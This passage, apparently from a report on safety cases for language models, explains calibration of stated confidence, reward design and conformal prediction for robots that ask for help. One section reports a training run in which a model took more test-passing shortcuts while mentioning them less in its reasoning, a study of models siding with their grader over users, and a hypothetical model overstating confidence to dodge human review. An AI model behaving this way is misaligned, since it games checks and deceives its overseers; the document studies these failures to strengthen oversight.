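A model can give different answers to the same question because it hasn't learned the answer, or because the question has several right answers. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) treats the first as epistemic uncertainty and the second as aleatoric. Suppose a user asks who won the US Open in 2024. A model that has learned the results may answer "Jannik Sinner" half the time and "Aryna Sabalenka" the other half, because Sinner won the men's tennis and Sabalenka the women's. Its semantic entropy is 1 bit, the same as that of a model that hasn't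 learned which of two men won the men's title and names each half the time.

Sampled answers can differ because the question is ambiguous or because the model lacks the relevant knowledge. One way to tell which is to have the model write several clarified versions of the question and then sample answers to each. If the answers agree within each version but differ between versions, the uncertainty comes from the question. Suppose the question is who won a certain tournament. If the answers still differ after the question specifies the men's tennis, the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The clarifications may be incomplete, though, for example if they cover only tennis and miss a golf tournament of the same name. The method also fails to detect missing knowledge when the model consistently gives the same wrong winner, because the answers agree.

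Ambiguous questions make the usual uncertainty signals less useful for finding errors. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which concerns medical questions, cites evidence that measures of total uncertainty, including agreement between samples, become much worse when the question is vague. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that measures such as semantic entropy predict errors better when combined with a separate signal of ambiguity. Learning that signal required questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear, and all the questions used were in English.

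Many studies avoid the issue by using clear questions. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that its test questions have negligible ambiguity and acknowledges that fully separating the two kinds of uncertainty is difficult. A score that detects ignorance on such a test may mostly detect vague wording on real users' questions.

### Claims for one version, one prompt and one set of tasks

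A developer can support a calibration claim about verbalized confidence by fixing the model version, effort setting, prompt and scale, and testing on questions from the intended use. To check that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, to within three percentage points, the developer needs about 380 such answers to different questions. ConfidenceBench has only 200 questions, and asking each one three times does not produce 600 independent tests. Because of the hard-easy effect, the developer should also report calibration separately for hard and easy questions. Otherwise, overconfidence on hard questions can cancel out underconfidence on easy ones in the average.

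Detection claims are more promising, since the better models in ConfidenceBench were clearly less confident when they were wrong. The developer can also choose whichever signal catches the most errors in a trial, or combine several. Sampling takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and it misses errors that the model repeats across samples. A hallucination rate can support a related claim, such as that a model declines at least 85% of the legal questions it cannot answer. But the rate doesn't include questions that the model declined but would have got right. To measure those false alarms, the developer has to make the model answer every question and compare the results.

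None of these signals supports a separation claim about an individual question. A developer could claim more narrowly that the model asks for clarification on a stated share of questions that people have labelled ambiguous, and seldom on clear ones. That would show that the model recognises the kind of ambiguity people labelled, but not that its remaining uncertainty is ignorance.

To claim a bound on the error rate, a developer can use a stated confidence of 99% only to select answers, and must then count the errors among them. If 300 independent answers given with 99% confidence contain no errors, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such answers are wrong. (Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee for sets of answers.) The 1% limit fails if users start to ask harder questions, because a model whose stated confidence drops too little on those questions will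 still give 99% confidence to answers that are wrong more often.

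## Language models trained to report calibrated confidence

A developer can train an overconfident language model to state better-calibrated confidence, but only with a reward that depends on the confidence stated. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model gets the same reward for a given answer whether it states 30% confidence or 99%.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

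In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that "I don't know" is never the best response when only right answers earn points. A guess at a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it scores about 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. The proof is trivial, but the result applies to nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, which grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

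They propose that every test question should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, then:

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero exactly when the chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses 1 point on average. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and the same answer gains 0.6 points on average. Testers can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check, for example, that at least 90% of the answers given at the 0.9 threshold are right. The model never has to state a percentage, but each test shows only whether its confidence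 is above or below one threshold.

### A reward for the right number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give an answer and a confidence q, and subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the formula simplifies to:

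expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. The model's average reward is 0.09 if it states 30% confidence, and 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27 if it states 90%. The 0.36 is a penalty that falls to zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, so the reward favors stating that chance. The 0.09 term grows with the chance of being right, so the reward also favors choosing the answer that is most likely to be right.

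Other penalties can remove that second incentive. The table gives the expected reward for the same question under four schemes.

| Reward | Best answer, 30% stated | Best answer, 90% stated | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Right answers minus Brier penalty | 0.09 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Right answers minus logarithmic penalty | −0.31 | −1.34 | 0 |

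Under the last two schemes, the model does best by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the logarithmic penalty, this is true whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

Damani and colleagues observed both failures. A model trained with the Brier penalty alone soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. A model trained with the logarithmic penalty to predict the next draw from five options gave an invalid answer nearly every time, although the same penalty caused no collapse on ordinary questions. The collapsed models had an accuracy of 0 but a perfect ECE and Brier score. A safety case that cites the ECE or Brier score therefore has to give the accuracy from the same test.

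### Results on trained and new tasks

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. During training, the model reasoned about the question, answered it, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. The researchers tested the trained model on HotpotQA and on six datasets not used in training.

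| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
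| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier penalty hardly affected accuracy on HotpotQA and almost eliminated the calibration error there. On new tasks, it reduced the error by more than half compared with ordinary training, but the remaining error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues say that the error on new tasks is often high. In a second experiment, with training on mathematics problems, the penalty also reduced the calibration error, from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects.

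The average for new tasks also combines errors in opposite directions. The calibration error was 0.06 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but 0.34 on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA. The SimpleQA error must be mostly overconfidence, because the model got only 12% of those questions right, and the CommonsenseQA error must be mostly underconfidence, because it got 91% right. This is the hard-easy effect again, even though the model was trained for calibration. The model trained only for right answers had a lower error on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, but only because it always stated high confidence and most of its answers happened to be right.

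The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its doubts before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The specially trained model's error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis, but was still far below the ordinary model's.

### Confidence values that a model never tries

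The proof that honest reporting earns the most reward does not guarantee that training will produce it, because in reinforcement learning a model learns only from the outputs it tries. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three small open reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. Even when their answers were wrong, the models mostly stated one of a few high values.

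In a simplified model of the training, the push towards a given confidence value is:

push = probability of stating the value × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 attempts out of 100 and 30% in the other. Under the Brier penalty, the push towards 30% is 0.01 × (−0.21 + 0.63), or about 0.004. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong. A very overconfident model that rarely states lower figures may therefore be slow to learn to do so.

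Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise, because the model mostly reported one of a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the share of the 50 answers that are correct and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is correct and 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are correct, the target is 70% for each correct answer and 20% for each wrong one, so the average target is 40%, the same as the model's accuracy on that question. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses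 for every target value, and it learns to imitate the reasoning only from correct responses.

They tested CalibSFT with five published reinforcement-learning methods, including Damani and colleagues'. On eight general-reasoning datasets not used in training, the ECE was between 24 and 48 percentage points without CalibSFT and between 17 and 19 with it. For Damani and colleagues' method, CalibSFT reduced the ECE from 31.2 to 18.2 points on these datasets and from 14.5 to 8.6 on mathematics. Even with this improvement, a developer who claimed an error of 9 points based on the mathematics tests would be wrong by a factor of about two on the general-reasoning datasets.

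CalibSFT without reinforcement learning nearly halved the calibration error on new tasks but reduced AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model stated lower confidence on average but became worse at identifying its wrong answers, so a safety case that relied on the model to hand over doubtful answers would be weaker after this training.

### Learning from examples alone

In 2025, Yibo Li and colleagues introduced ConfTuner, which uses a Brier-style penalty as the loss in supervised fine-tuning. They report better calibration on a range of reasoning tasks, including some outside the training data. Miao and Ungar point out that such methods retrain the model without using the signals of accuracy already present in its activations.

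Supervised training can also fail completely if the examples are badly chosen. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to state how often it answers a question correctly. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli registered the plan, including the stopping conditions, before collecting the evaluation data.

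Cacioli planned to keep only questions for which the model's most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn false answers. This removed 893 questions, nearly all the examples with low confidence targets. The model learned to state high confidence almost every time. On new trivia questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, so Cacioli stopped, as planned.

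In a later experiment outside the registered plan, Cacioli put the excluded questions back. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained with the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501. However, the repaired model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers with 5% confidence and 77.1% of those with 95%, which gives a calibration error of about 18 points. A safety case could use such a model to support a detection claim on trivia questions, but not a calibration claim.

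The ability hardly carried over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, where AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but the trained model also wrote its answers in a different format, so it is unclear how much of the gain reflects better answers. The repair needs a registered replication because Cacioli designed it after seeing why the first attempt had failed.

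### Training pressure on what a model reports

A language model's stated confidence earns reward, so training can change the statement without changing what it describes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

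Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but shortcut-related features became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that only counted the words would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, the run was small and was not part of any production model.

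The experiment measured descriptions of behaviour, not percentages of confidence. A Brier penalty also works differently, because it penalises a wrong answer less when the model reports lower confidence. The danger arises when another part of training penalises expressions of doubt.

Suppose a system passes every answer below 80% confidence to a person, and the developer subtracts a penalty from the model's reward for each referral because human reviewers are expensive. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% earns 0.09 minus the penalty on average, and stating 80% earns 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16. If the penalty is more than 0.25, the model earns more by stating 80%, which keeps the doubtful answer from reaching a reviewer.

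A second danger is that the model learns what its grader accepts. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research published a test for this, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained each version on documents that described what its grader wanted and what others, such as its users, wanted. Later versions sided with the grader more often. The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it.

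Neither test measured confidence. A proper scoring rule rewards a model most for stating the probability that the grader will accept its answer. This equals the probability that the answer is right if the grader is perfect, but can differ if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the grader accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones. The model then earns the most reward by stating a confidence of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 65%, which would look perfectly calibrated in a test that used the same grader. Damani and colleagues reduced the problem in mathematics by keeping only questions with numerical answers, which a program can check almost without error. Few uses that need a safety case have answers this easy to check.

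### When a self-report can count as evidence

If a model has been trained to report its confidence, the developer has to compare those reports with its actual errors, as with any other score. The developer also has to list every reward and penalty in training that could have affected the stated confidence, including those for tone, refusing to answer and handing over to a person. If any of them discouraged low confidence, the developer has to test whether the model overstates its confidence in the cases where doing so would have increased its reward.

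It is essential to check the model's reported confidence against a sample of its answers, graded by a method that played no part in the training. For a medical system, the grade might come from a later laboratory result. The sample should come from actual use, because a model that has learned to produce answers that graders rate highly might behave differently in an obvious test. Even a small sample can reveal a large error. If a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and is calibrated, the probability that 35 or fewer are right is below one in 10,000. The developer has to repeat the check after any further training, even for an unrelated purpose, because that training may also change the confidence the model reports.

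Developers can check some aspects of calibration without graded answers. For example, if a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence in different answers to it should not add up to more than 100%. The sums for Damani and colleagues' model were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on new tasks, so a developer could have seen that calibration had not carried over. A model can pass this check and still be wrong, for instance by stating 90% for one false answer and 10% for another.

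A developer can also compare the self-report with a probe, a simple program that predicts from the model's activations whether an answer is right. Before any training, the best probe on Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.837 on trivia questions, while stated confidence scored 0.554, rising to 0.774 after Cacioli's repair. Miao and Ungar used a probe's estimate to adjust a model's stated confidence, which reduced calibration errors by a factor of four to seven. Training doesn't directly reward a probe's output, so pressure to sound confident may affect it less, unless the developer uses the probe as a reward.

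But probes can also fail on new tasks. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, a probe on the ordinary model had a calibration error of 0.10 on HotpotQA and 0.38 on new tasks, where its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance. The trained self-report did better on both measures. Agreement between the probe and the self-report therefore cannot replace graded answers from the new task, though disagreement is a reason to grade more answers.

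## Conformal prediction: a statistical guarantee added to any model

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the late 1990s, replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It uses the model's confidence only as a score for comparing cases, so the guarantee holds even if that confidence is badly calibrated.

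### From a score to a set of answers

Suppose a hospital wants sets of diagnoses that contain the right one for 90% of patients. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a score that is high when an answer fits a case badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives the answer.
2. The developer takes 99 patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data, and calculates the score of each patient's true diagnosis. These patients are the calibration set.
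3. The developer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n patients and a permitted error rate of α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. If a patient's three possible diagnoses have probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10%, the set contains the first two.

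The guarantee requires the 99 calibration patients and the new patient to be exchangeable, which means their order carries no information. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. The new patient's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores (ties aside). It falls within the threshold when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%.

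This argument works for any model. A model that assigned probabilities at random would also reach 90%, but its sets would be too large to be useful. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) therefore calls the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. Too few calibration cases also make the sets useless. With a 95% target and 18 patients, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th smallest score, which does not exist, so the set has to contain every diagnosis.

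The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 99 patients, the coverage from one set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and about one set in six gives less than 87%. A developer who will calibrate only once should set the target coverage higher than the figure in the safety case.

### Coverage for groups and individuals

Prediction sets with 90% coverage overall can have 95% coverage for nine tenths of patients and only 45% for the rest, since 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25.

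If the developer knows which groups matter, setting a separate threshold for each group restores the guarantee within that group. But each group then needs its own calibration cases. If only ten of the 99 patients belong to the rare group, its threshold is the highest of their ten scores. With eight or fewer patients, the group's prediction sets have to contain every diagnosis.

No method can extend this coverage guarantee to every individual without further assumptions. When inputs include exact measurements, no calibration patient is identical to the new one, so the calibration data are informative about the new patient only if similar patients have similar outcomes. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that a method that guarantees coverage for every such input, whatever the population, gives intervals of infinite average length.

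Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Aiming for 99.5% coverage overall is a crude way to meet it, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, although guarantees are possible for a limited class of groups, such as patients with similar measurements. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025), applied papers sometimes wrongly describe ordinary coverage as "personalized".

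### When the inputs change

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If the group with 45% coverage grows from a tenth of patients to half, overall coverage falls from 90% to 70%, even though the model and threshold have not changed.

Hullman and colleagues describe two kinds of repair. In the first, the developer gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new inputs. In this example, each patient from the rare group would count nine times as much as a patient outside it. This works only if the developer knows the new proportions and the patients within each group have not changed.

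The second repair adjusts the threshold after every case. If a miss raises the threshold by nine small steps and a hit lowers it by one, it settles where one case in ten is a miss. This method can adapt to changes that nobody predicted, but somebody has to find out the right answer for every case. It also controls only the long-run miss rate, so many misses may occur just after a sudden change.

### A robot that asks for help

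*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, introduced KnowNo, the best-known use of conformal prediction with a language model. A user might tell a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model (Google's PaLM 2 in most tests) writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option is labelled with a letter, and the model's token probability for that letter is the option's score. If the conformal set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose from the set.

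Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 scenarios, which took between 1.5 and 4 hours to label. They wanted 99% confidence that this particular calibration set would give the promised coverage. For an 85% target, this requires setting the threshold as if the target were about 89%.

Multi-step tasks need a different calibration because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps of one task are not exchangeable. Whole tasks still can be. Ren and colleagues scored each calibration task by the step where the model was least confident of the right action. A threshold set from these scores covers all the steps of a task together. Calibrating single steps to 90% would cover only about 73% of three-step tasks if misses were independent.

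Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%, and the other did kitchen tasks, with a target of 85%. The Simple Set method adds options from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. Ren and colleagues tuned this threshold so that Simple Set gave the same rate of correct plans as KnowNo.

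| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Help requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | never |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |

KnowNo met both targets for correct plans and asked for less help than Simple Set. But in the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. A safety case that cited the 85% as a rate of completed tasks would have been wrong. Much of the success also came from the person, whom the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials.

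The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among the tasks the robot does alone. In the kitchen, the plan was wrong in 13% of tasks, and the robot acted without help in 33%. If all the wrong plans had been in that 33%, the robot would have been wrong in 39% of the tasks it did alone, and the guarantee would still have held.

### Later robot planners

*CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to make its answer sets smaller, so that the robot asks less often. It then applies conformal prediction to the new model in the usual way, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

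*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any action it chooses. The system samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A language model then compares the descriptions with the instruction, and "none of the above" is one of its options. If the prediction set contains several options, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to correct its movements and learns from the correction. In a task with a cup, people had to control the robot for 6% of the steps, compared with 16% when disagreement within an ensemble triggered the request.

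The choice of score made a large difference. When the language model reasoned step by step and then stated probabilities, the robot asked for clarification in nearly every case in some tests. Yuan and colleagues got fewer unnecessary questions by having the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning. For example, an instruction to use "my dominant-hand side" could mean left or right. Coverage with this score reached the 85% target, but each test had only 40 cases, so chance could easily move the result by six percentage points.

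### Limiting the average loss

Some errors are worse than others, and ordinary conformal prediction counts only whether the set contains the right answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend it to any loss that has a maximum and never increases as the set grows. The developer chooses the least cautious threshold for which:

(n × average loss on the calibration set + largest possible loss) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

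In one example, a program marks the pixels that show a polyp in a medical image of the gut, and the loss is the share of the polyp that it misses. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the average loss on those images can be at most 9.91%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss on new images was 9.87%. The limit applies to the average over images, so the program could mark nine polyps completely and miss the tenth.

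If the loss can increase as the set grows, the method can miss its guarantee by any amount. A developer can avoid this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any more cautious one, but the result may be far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends more fundamentally on stability, which roughly means that adding one case hardly changes the chosen threshold.

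A robot that asks for help has this problem, because each answer changes what it does next and a stricter threshold can lead to fewer requests overall. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests each candidate threshold on whole tasks. The paper's system, R2-VLA, controls a simulated robot arm. A small network predicts how far the arm's next movement would be from an expert's. If that distance is above the threshold, the expert takes over, which in these tests is another trained program.

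To approve a threshold, the developer runs complete tasks and counts the failures. Suppose the failure rate must be no higher than 20%. With only one candidate threshold, 30 or fewer failures in 200 runs would be enough for 95% confidence that it meets this limit. With ten candidates, one is more likely to pass by luck, so each is allowed at most 25 failures. Of the thresholds that pass, the developer uses the one that leads to the fewest requests for help.

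R2-VLA reached its target in 11 of 12 settings. In the other, 78.9% of tasks were completed, against a target of 80%. Some targets were low, at 35% or 40% for the longest tasks. The next table gives averages for one of the three robot models. The last three rules in the table went through the same calibration with the same targets.

| When the robot asks for help | Steps with help | Tasks completed |
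|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 62.8% |
| At random | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| When the scene looks unlike its stored examples | 59.6% | 68.1% |
| When its action probabilities are spread out | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| When the network predicts a large error | 49.0% | 72.0% |

The system stores the expert's corrections and uses them in later tasks. This changes the robot's behaviour even though its weights stay fixed, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold. Liu and colleagues therefore recalibrate with new runs after every update. They also divide the permitted 5% chance of a mistaken approval among the rounds, so six rounds would get 0.83% each.

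### Certified deferral

A developer can also limit the error rate among the answers that a model gives without human help, which KnowNo's guarantee does not do. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tests this with 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Each model answers multiple-choice questions and states its confidence, and answers with confidence below a threshold go to a person. Shen counts the errors among the remaining answers in a calibration set of 200 questions, calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate, and corrects it for the number of thresholds tried.

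Two proofs show why recalibrating the confidence cannot replace this test. First, a correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones any better, because a threshold could already select any group of answers that it can select afterwards. Gemma3-1B's calibration error on science questions fell from 0.687 to 0.030 after such a correction, but its AUROC was still 0.516, barely better than chance.

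Second, temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it. If a model's confidence is always above 50% and it is right less than half the time, its calibration error is at least the difference between 50% and its accuracy. The smallest model correctly answered 22.4% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so its error could not fall below 0.276. The best temperature gave 0.283.

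With an error limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and test received a certificate.

| Model and test | Answers the model may give alone | Errors among them in a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science questions | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science questions | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No combination passed with a limit of 10%. At that limit, with 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answered all 200 calibration questions could pass with at most eight errors (4%). The procedure can also fail to certify a model whose error rate is within the limit. Gemma3-12B received no certificate for science questions at the 20% limit, although it could have answered every test question and stayed within the limit, with 89.2% correct.

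The certificates don't carry over to other tasks. When Shen used thresholds from the science questions on TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Larger models may do better, since the stated confidence of these small ones was mostly high whether or not their answers were right. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in the reasoning models they studied.

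### The bound claim and its conditions

In a safety case for a robot like KnowNo, the developer might claim that its answer sets contain the right action at every step in at least 85% of tasks from a stated source, with 99% confidence in the calibration. To extend this to a claim about completed tasks, the developer has to add further conditions and monitor all of them.

| Condition | How it could fail | What to check in use |
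|---|---|---|
| New tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks | Users move the robot to a different kitchen | The mix of tasks, and the miss rate in a random labelled sample |
| The model, prompt, score and memory stay the same | A supplier updates the language model | Version records, with a new calibration after each change |
| The calibration labels are right | A labeller overlooks the metal bowl | A second person's labels for a sample |
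| The text given to the model describes the scene | The camera system misses an object | Descriptions compared with the actual scene |
| The person asked for help chooses correctly | A tired user picks the first option | Answers to questions with a known solution |
| The robot can carry out the action | It drops the bowl | Failures that follow a correct plan |

A sudden rise in requests for help is a useful warning because the developer can see it without labels. But if the model is confidently wrong in the new setting, coverage can fall while the rate of requests stays the same. The developer can detect this only with labelled cases. If coverage had dropped from 85% to 70%, a random sample of 100 labelled tasks would contain about 30 misses instead of 15.

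The claim suits error limits of a few per cent better than very small ones, because the number of labelled cases required grows in inverse proportion to the limit, as it does in the failure-free tests of the stop-sign reader. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in 500 takes at least 499 calibration cases, and one in ten million takes about ten million. The 15% of tasks outside the guarantee may include both harmless mistakes and fires. A developer can use risk control to set a separate, lower limit for dangerous errors, but only with enough labelled cases to support it.

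The coverage guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but a poor score can make human help less reliable, and the claim about completed tasks depends on that help. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which favoured certain answer letters regardless of content, KnowNo still met its 85% target for correct plans, but it asked for help in 86% of kitchen tasks instead of 67%. Somebody who has to answer that many questions may stop reading them carefully and choose the wrong bowl.
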